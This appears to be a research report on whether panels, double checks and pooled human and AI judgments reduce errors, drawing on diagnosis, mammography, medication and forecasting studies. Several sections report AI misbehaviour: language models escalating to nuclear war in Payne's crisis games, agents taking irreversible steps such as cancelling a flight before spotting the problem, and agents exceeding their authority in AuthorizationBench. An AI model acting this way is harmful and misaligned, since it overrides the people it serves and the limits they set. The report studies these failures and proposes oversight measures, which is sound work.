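Results are better when people and models contribute separate answers and a formula combines them. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 answers from physicians on an online training platform, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

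The formula gave a diagnosis more points the higher it ranked on a list, and gave more weight to more accurate sources. Zöller and colleagues set the weights using some of the cases and tested them on the rest. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and all-physician or all-model groups. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models made the group more accurate. Adding a physician to any of the five models also improved accuracy, even though four of the models were better than the average physician.

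Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55% to 65% of the time. When both members of a pair were wrong, they were more likely to rank the same wrong diagnosis first if both were models than if one was a physician and the other a model.

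Physicians' and models' errors were still far from independent. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in at most 38% of those a model had missed. For the model that missed the fewest cases, this means both it and a physician missed the diagnosis in about 21% to 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent.

The open-ended format also helped, because wrong answers tend to scatter across tens of thousands of possible disorders. The benefit could be much smaller for a yes-or-no decision about whether to operate.

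The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably leave physicians fewer mistakes to correct. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for their educational value, so Zöller and colleagues consider the gains an upper limit on what to expect in practice. They counted a missed cold the same as a missed cancer, and did not examine what treatments would have followed from the diagnoses. The study is good evidence that mixed groups can be more accurate on average, but it doesn't show that they make fewer catastrophic errors.

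### Too much reliance and too little

People can follow bad advice (over-reliance) or ignore good advice (under-reliance). In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, under-reliance did more damage. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. They usually kept their first answer and were only slightly better than chance at recognizing good advice. For hotel reviews, accepting more advice would have helped, because the AI was right 87% of the time.

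However, telling people to trust AI more would be risky as a general remedy. Unless they also got better at telling good advice from bad, they would follow more bad advice along with more good advice. On the income task in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people already gave up most of their right answers when all three AIs were wrong.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their initial errors after receiving AI advice, but they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from the AI.

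In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group that used it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

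Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 drops were by a single point. The AI also reduced the number of very low scores, which is more relevant to irreversible choices than the average score. But a low score on a written case isn't necessarily a catastrophic error, and the trial was far too small to measure how often advice leads to a fatal error.

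Heavy reliance on AI could also erode the skills people need to check it. Berger and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence, along with research showing that people who rely on GPS learn their surroundings more slowly and less accurately. The long-term effects remain unclear, and some education studies find benefits when people try a problem themselves before using AI. The confirmation tree should help preserve skill because everyone in it judges cases unaided, though it also depends on that skill, as the hotel reviews showed.

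### Whether advised people remain independent

A mixed panel may be less diverse than it looks if its human members have consulted the panel's AI model. Suppose two doctors are each right 70% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that both doctors see the model's answer before they vote. When it conflicts with a doctor's own answer, the doctor accepts it 34% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong, which are the rates Berger and colleagues found.

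| | Doctors vote unaided | Doctors see the model's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Each doctor right | 70.0% | 75.4% |
| Majority of the three right | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| All three wrong | 1.8% | 3.9% |

Each doctor becomes more accurate and the majority vote improves slightly, but all three are wrong together more than twice as often. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would see an improvement. But if it operated only after a unanimous vote, its main safeguard against unnecessary operations could be much weaker.

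Real doctors may depend on the same model more or less than this. Spiro's forecasting study found no clear sign that people had begun to copy models' errors, but it was too small to rule this out. Berger and colleagues cite experiments in which people who used language models came up with less varied ideas as a group, so some loss of independence seems likely.

Models can lose their independence as well. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial had instructions to analyze each case independently, but in one arm it received the doctor's answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI went first. Doctors may have taken this agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating their own answers.

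A hospital can avoid this by giving the model only the patient's file and recording the doctors' judgments before anyone sees the model's answer. This could lower average accuracy somewhat. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who gave their own answer first.

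## Simulated crises and agents that can do lasting damage

In a simulation, the player or user has to live with the result of a decision, at least until the simulation ends. This makes simulations closer to irreversible choices than written tests, where a wrong answer has no consequences.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's framing strongly affected them.

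Those models are now old, and most of the earlier studies asked for a single decision. Payne ran longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

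The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of a strategic strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from only 14 results per model, so the 7% is a single game. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

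An action just short of the worst one can still be irreversible, as one of GPT-5.2's accidents shows. The model had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into all-out war. An advisor who judged only the intended strikes would have missed much of the danger.

Time pressure seems to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude typically escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, a model that looks restrained in a test without time pressure could be dangerous in an emergency.

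As Payne describes them, none of these simulations compared a single AI advisor with a panel. Payne's models made the decisions themselves and nobody could overrule them, so the games can't show whether a panel would have prevented any of the strikes.

A rough calculation suggests that a majority vote might not have helped. It assumes that every use of nuclear weapons was a mistake and that the first column of the table gives each model's chance of approving one. If the models' votes were independent, a majority of the three would approve use 86% of the time, as often as Claude alone. Requiring all three to approve would reduce the rate to 43%, or to 64% if their approvals overlapped as much as possible. The true figures could be very different, because the three models never judged the same position, and a model might advise more cautiously than it plays.

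### Agents that notice the problem too late

Software agents already take actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or canceling bookings. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether such agents hold back when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should act in the first task but not in the second, where, for example, a fact is missing, the evidence conflicts or a tool is broken. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first task and declines or asks a question in the second, so an agent that always refuses scores zero and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

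The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. A low score can come from acting too readily or from holding back too often. Performance on pairs like these was only weakly related to skill at completing tasks, so a panel of the most capable models would not necessarily be careful.

Some agents recognized the problem only after they had done the damage. In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, then finds no suitable seat. It accurately reports that it couldn't complete the booking, but the user no longer has a flight.

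Models also behaved differently on the same task. In one case, they had to confirm that a legal document was the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The file was labeled 2024, but the official registry listed 2025 as the approved version. Some models wrote the briefing and others didn't, and only some in each group told the user that they couldn't properly do the task. Models got credit only if they withheld the briefing and told the user.

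Differences like these are what could make a panel useful, provided that no agent can cancel the flight on its own.

The timing of the vote matters too. In 97 of the 263 pairs, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started using its tools, so a panel that approved the plan at the outset could not have known about it. It would be safer to let the agent look things up freely and hold the vote just before its first irreversible step, when the panel can see what the agent has found.

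### Judging an action and carrying it out

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models treat irreversible actions differently. Ten models judged 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one pair, a user tells the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. In the first version, the agent would move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days. In the second, it would delete the image permanently.

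All ten models acted less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether the user had asked for the action had a much larger effect, changing the rate by 78 to 100 points. These figures are rough because each feature had only 12 pairs, and some of the reversibility pairs also differed in other ways.

The models were much less likely to check with the user when they had to carry out the task themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. All the other models also asked less often. The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because several things changed at once. For example, the models no longer saw a proposed action, and nothing in the task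 mentioned permission.

This is a reason for panel designers to have the agent write down its next action and let other models review it. Models seem more cautious as reviewers, so even a second copy of the same model might catch some mistakes. That difference is also a reason not to give a model control of the tools just because it gave careful advice.

Clear rules may help more than extra advisors. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models Pochampally tested were right 97% to 100% of the time. A rule such as "ask before deleting anything permanently" takes little effort to add, and models will probably follow it. But somebody has to foresee the danger and write the rule, and the test cases were simpler than most real ones.

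### Ten answers from one model

An agent could also answer the same question several times and act only if its answers agree. In *IRIS*, Manna, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tried this with a system that automates calculations on crystal structures. When a calculation fails one of the system's checks, a language model can choose a repair from a list or stop and hand the case to a person. They gave nine models from three companies 53 such failures, ten times each, and worked out what would happen if a repair went ahead only when at least k of a model's ten answers chose it.

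Raising k from 1 to 10 sent more cases to a person but hardly reduced the share of cases that got a harmful repair. Depending on the model, 1.7% to 15.7% of individual answers chose a harmful repair, and the model usually repeated the same one. On average, 92% to nearly 100% of a model's ten answers to a case were identical, so there was little disagreement for a strict threshold to detect.

As in the earlier tests of pooled answers, repetition helps only with random mistakes. A threshold of ten would almost always stop a mistake that a model makes half the time (0.5¹⁰ is about one in 1,000), but it would not stop one that the model makes every time.

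In one case, the system had mapped a material's energy and found the lowest point so close to the edge of the map that there might have been a lower one outside it. Adding detail to the map would not help, and the right answer was to stop. The nine models chose to add detail in 89 of their 90 answers. With k = 1, all nine would have gone ahead with the wrong repair. With k = 10, eight still would have. Only Claude Opus 5.5 would have handed the case to a person, because it stopped in one of its ten attempts.

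A panel of all nine models would have failed here too, because they were all given the same misleading instruction that this type of failure meant the map needed more detail. But in two other cases, four of the models usually chose a harmful repair while the other five usually stopped. A majority vote would normally have been to stop in both cases, whereas asking one of the four ten times would have made its mistake look well supported.

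Manna and colleagues found two changes that worked better than repetition. Adding three sentences to correct the instructions cut harmful choices from 25.6% to 0.6% on the 11 cases where the models should have stopped because no listed repair addressed the problem. They wrote those sentences after seeing the mistakes and tested them on the same cases, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. The other change was to remove from each list the repairs that weren't meant for that type of failure. With these shorter lists and the original instructions, 0.17% of decisions were harmful across all 53 cases.

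The system also checks the result after every repair, and in replays of stored calculations these checks caught every wrong result. This works because the system can discard a bad calculation and try again. A surgeon can't undo a bad kidney operation, so remedies that work before the action are more relevant to irreversible choices.

### A budget for irreversible actions

Voting on each action separately can miss harm that builds up through many small steps. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military AI agents. Each action gets a score ι between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorization to release a weapon scores 1. The system adds up the scores of everything the agent has done:

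I = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the agent's use of its budget reaches the limit a commander has set, it must pause until a person reauthorizes it. It must also present its planned sequences of actions in advance, with an estimate of how much of the budget they would use.

For example, an agent with a budget of 5 would have to pause after 20 actions that each score 0.25. A panel might have approved all 20, because none of them looked serious alone. Groups of agents can also share a limit. In Sahoo's illustration, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5 each but a joint budget of 25, so the group could have to pause even if no drone had reached its own limit.

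A budget is a poor safeguard against one catastrophic action. A limit of 5 on the summed scores would, by itself, let an agent take five completely irreversible actions before it had to pause. It would make sense to also require advance approval, perhaps from a panel, for any single action above a certain score.

The budget also works only if the scores are accurate. If the developers classify canceling a flight as reversible because the user can buy another ticket, the agent can strand any number of travelers without using up its budget.

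Sahoo demonstrates the budget only in an invented surveillance mission and says the framework's measures still need to be calibrated with real data. The demonstration is therefore no evidence of how much harm a budget would prevent or how often it would interrupt useful work. If the limit is too low, people will get constant requests for approval and may start granting them without much thought.

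### How far simulated stakes predict real conduct

The models in Payne's study were playing a game that one side had to win, and the instructions described the leader of one of the two countries as tolerant of risk. A model might well treat a nuclear strike as an ordinary move in such a game, so Payne's figures are not estimates of the chance that an AI system would use real nuclear weapons.

However, imaginary stakes probably don't fully explain the models' aggression. The human experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study were also responding to a simulated crisis, yet they were less aggressive than the models. This is modest evidence that the difference came partly from the models themselves, though newer models may behave differently.

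Pochampally's experiment compares what models say with what they do more directly, although the tools were simulated. Each model tended to use the proposed tool more often in the scenarios where it more often said it would act, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. But the models that most often said they would act were not the ones that used the tool most. A questionnaire can therefore help identify situations where a particular model is likely to be careless, but it is a bad way to choose the most careful model for a panel.

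Pochampally describes AuthorizationBench (2026), which contains 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Across four models and several setups, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions. The 44 real cases confirm that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they can't show how common it is because something had already gone wrong in all of them.

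An organization could get better evidence from its own work by having several agents prepare real actions without carrying them out, and asking people to record which actions they would have refused. Since every agent would face the same cases, the results would also show how often all of them made the same dangerous mistake.

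## Double checks and panels in practice

Evidence on how well double checks and panels work in practice ranges from a randomized trial with more than 100,000 women to arguments supported by almost no data.

### Two readers for a mammogram

In European breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, which is called double reading. Doctors can soon correct the mistake of calling a healthy woman back for more tests, but a missed cancer may have spread by the next appointment. Double reading still misses some cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one) on the earlier mammogram.

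The Swedish MASAI trial compared double reading with a mixed panel of AI and radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. In the AI group, a specialized AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas for them.

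| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less reading work. If that means 44% fewer readings, about 88% of the mammograms in this group had only one human reader.

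The rate of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the drop could easily be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but doesn't show that the method would reduce missed cancers elsewhere.

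The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if it had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its share would have been 78.4%. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm, and it will take later screening rounds to tell.

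MASAI is good evidence that AI can take over much of the second radiologist's work without a large loss of safety, at least with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial can't show whether the mixed panel is safer than AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Unlike the people in a hybrid confirmation tree, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so their judgments weren't independent of the AI.

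### Two nurses for a dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The check is independent if each nurse verifies the drug, the dose and the other details separately. It is primed if one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by asking "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies that measured the effect of double checks or how often nurses did them. Three were of good quality, and two of those compared double with single checks:

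- An observational study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital associated double checks with 56% lower odds of an error.
- A randomized simulation with 43 pairs of nurses found that 33% of the double-check group caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-check group, a difference that could have been chance. All of the double-check group caught a wrong drug, compared with 54%. But this group was giving insulin and the other was giving midazolam, a sedative, so the drug may have made nurses more careful.

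The largest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients. There were 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 without them. However, the researchers relied partly on voluntary reports, and errors fell on all three wards as the trial went on. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to show that double checks reduce errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use them judiciously. Both positions are reasonable, since a lack of good studies doesn't show that a check is useless.

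In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required double checks for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses did an independent check for only 36, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

Doses with a required check had 11% lower odds of an error, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit is still possible. When checks were optional, nurses did them for 26% of doses, and these doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may check more carefully when they choose to, or the nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway.

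Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) tested independent double checking in a randomized trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. They had 82 nurses prepare drugs in 41 simulated sessions with planted errors. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when they checked alone and 77.7% when two of them checked independently.

If both nurses in a pair had checked as well as a lone nurse and missed errors independently, the pair would have caught about 89% of the errors (1 − 0.337²). Adding the second nurse therefore gave about half the improvement expected from independent checks.

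The whole benefit came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years of experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, though that drop could be due to chance. A pair catches every error that either member catches, so it can do worse than a lone nurse only if both members check less well than they would alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and there were signs of it in the trial. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

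Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. That figure is for individual nurses, and the pairs caught more errors overall.

Koyama and colleagues describe other reasons why a second checker may add little. Checking becomes automatic, junior nurses hesitate to correct senior ones, and a nurse who trusts a colleague expects the dose to be right. A second nurse can also check the step that contains a mistake and miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

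Many of these problems come from how hospitals organize the work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms or the lack of a second nurse. In the children's hospital, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. This leaves less time for other care, which can also prevent deaths.

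Some hospitals have therefore tried removing the requirement. Westbrook reports that Konwinski and colleagues (2024) monitored 4,417 children over 40 months in an American intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. This is reassuring about common errors, but a unit of that size could easily go 40 months without a rare fatal mistake that a double check might prevent. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British program that plans to test safe single-checking in a trial that assigns whole groups of staff or wards.

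A surgeon who shows one model's recommendation to a second model and asks whether it is right is also doing a primed check.

### Pooled forecasts of an epidemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combined forecasts from dozens of research groups. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026; first released in 2025) examines how much combining them helped. The evidence is observational, but the groups made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

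The comparison covers 28 models' forecasts of deaths between April 2020 and November 2021. The baseline is a naive forecast, which assumes the latest number will stay the same. The median model's average error was 13% lower than the naive forecast's, the best single model's was 33% lower, and the pooled forecast's was 34% lower.

Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that pooling the 28 models would have beaten the naive forecast by 97% if each model had beaten it by only 5%, with no bias and fully independent errors. This figure is too high because they divide the typical error by 28. Averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the *variance* by 28, so the typical error falls by a factor of √28, or about 5.3. The improvement would have been about 82%, still far more than the 34% observed.

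Correlated errors can explain most of the gap. Dudley and Eisenberg measured an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of a subset of the models. By the variance formula for correlated advisors, 28 models with that correlation are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and averaging them lowers the typical error by 22%. Lowering the median model's error by 22% would put it 32% below the naive forecast's, which is very close to the real figure. Some of that closeness is luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases, not deaths, and the models varied in accuracy and had some bias.

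Most of the groups used similar methods and relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into four clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.91. They recommend rewarding models for what they add to the pool, such as information from wastewater, even if those models are less accurate on their own.

The pooled forecast was only one percentage point better than the best model, but it was still useful because nobody could know in advance which model would be best. The median model's error was about a third larger than the pooled forecast's (0.87 versus 0.66). Pooling also protected health officials against relying on a model that failed badly. For influenza, the pooled forecast did less well against the best models, ranking second in 2021 and fifth out of 17 in 2022, but it was still safer than choosing a model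 at random.

These scores are averages, so they can't show how well the pool would predict a disaster. If most of the models extrapolate from the same recent case counts, they could all miss a sudden surge. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest giving more weight to errors that would change a public health decision, such as underestimating how many hospital beds a region will need.

### When more guards make a site less secure

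After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons:

- **Common-mode failure.** An extra component can cause everything to fail at once. A second aircraft engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but it is also another engine that could catch fire and destroy the plane. In a guard force, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers.
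- **Shirking.** Each guard may be less careful because others are on duty.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer because of the extra protection may take more risks.

If one guard in 1,000 secretly works for the attackers, the chance that a force includes at least one insider is 0.5% with five guards and 2% with 20.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance and raised other problems. A site that hires quickly may do worse background checks, and one that extends shifts will have tired guards. But he pointed out that extra guards could still bring a net benefit, depending on how strong these effects are, and nobody had published data on that.

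He demonstrated this with Sagan's own example of shirking. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each additional guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they succeed or fail independently:

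| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | nearly 100% |

If shirking is modeled by subtraction, a third guard makes the site slightly less secure, and six guards are useless. If it is modeled by a multiplier of 0.95, shirking is not a practical concern. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, because many facilities have large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't think guards become useless after the first five.

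Extra guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might fight, and it could also survive a traitor more easily. If three attackers face five guards, one guard changing sides would put the defenders in serious trouble, but a single traitor among 20 guards would hardly matter.

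Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. The simulated officials hired more guards whenever security seemed too low, but their capacity to supervise the guards stayed the same. Security improved at first, then declined as insiders got in. Shirking made the decline worse, while overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but its results depend on assumed numbers, so it can't establish how often extra guards do harm.

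Real attacks are too rare to settle this either. Bunn recommends collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers and guards fight with equipment similar to laser tag. These exercises have exposed real weaknesses, though guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk.

### What the two-person rule protects against

Bunn notes that people who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version.

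The rule mainly protects against one person who is malicious or unstable. It may also catch an honest mistake if the second person is paying attention. When both people have to take part in an action, one person who is optimistic about the outcome can't trigger it alone.

A two-person rule doesn't protect against two insiders who cooperate, or against false information that deceives both people. It may also fail if the second person is afraid to contradict a superior. Like any unanimity rule, it can block an urgently needed action.

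If one person in 1,000 is an insider and a site pairs people at random, about one pair in a million will consist of two insiders. But the rate could be much higher if insiders can arrange to work together, or if the same flaw in the background checks let both in.

Bunn supports the rule with reasoning and existing practice, but does not compare sites that use it with sites that don't. The medication studies show that two people can be present without both checking.

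### Two people by law

The European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14* (European Commission), an organization that uses such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

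For example, a system might compare a face from a security camera with an index of pictures from the internet. The European Commission does not count a system that only verifies a person's claimed identity, or one at a stadium entrance where visitors step up to the camera to be let in.

The law makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the check from some of the cases where it matters most.

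The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

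Article 14(5) requires two people, so an organization could not satisfy it by having a second AI system confirm the first one's match, or by combining one person with any number of models. The two people must check the match separately, but the article doesn't require them to examine the pictures before learning what the system concluded. Since the system has already made the match, their checks could easily become primed, like most of those in the children's hospital. Another provision of Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust AI too readily, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

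The rule also guards only against false matches. It requires people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but not to look again when the system fails to recognize someone. There is no evidence yet of how well the legal requirement works. Researchers could start by measuring how often the second person rejects a match the first has accepted.

### Catching rare errors

Observing checks in routine use can show whether people carry them out as intended. In the 2018 simulation that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, every nurse in the double-check group did the check as instructed, but in the children's hospital only 1% of the required checks were independent. Observation can also reveal what a short experiment misses, such as the nursing hours that checks take and consequences that take years to appear, like interval cancers.

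In laboratory tests, researchers can plant as many errors as they need. Westbrook and colleagues created 640 chances to detect an error in 41 sessions. On a real ward, only about 1% to 4% of medication errors cause harm, according to Koyama and colleagues, and fatal ones are much rarer. But researchers can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and participants may be looking for them.

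Even very large trials can miss differences in rare outcomes. MASAI included nearly 106,000 women, too few to establish whether the 12% drop in interval cancers was real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group. If a single advisor made a catastrophic error once in 100,000 decisions and a panel halved that rate, a trial would need about 4.7 million decisions in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

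A hospital can get an early estimate of how many errors both checkers miss by recording what each one finds before they compare notes. Suppose the first checker finds 80 errors and the second finds 70, including 60 that the first also found. Together they have found 90. The first checker caught 60 of the second's 70 errors, or 86%. If the first checker caught the same share of all errors, there were about 93 in total (80/0.86), and both checkers missed about three. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way.

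This estimate assumes that the two checkers miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the checkers will find many of the same easy ones, and the true number that both missed will be higher than three.
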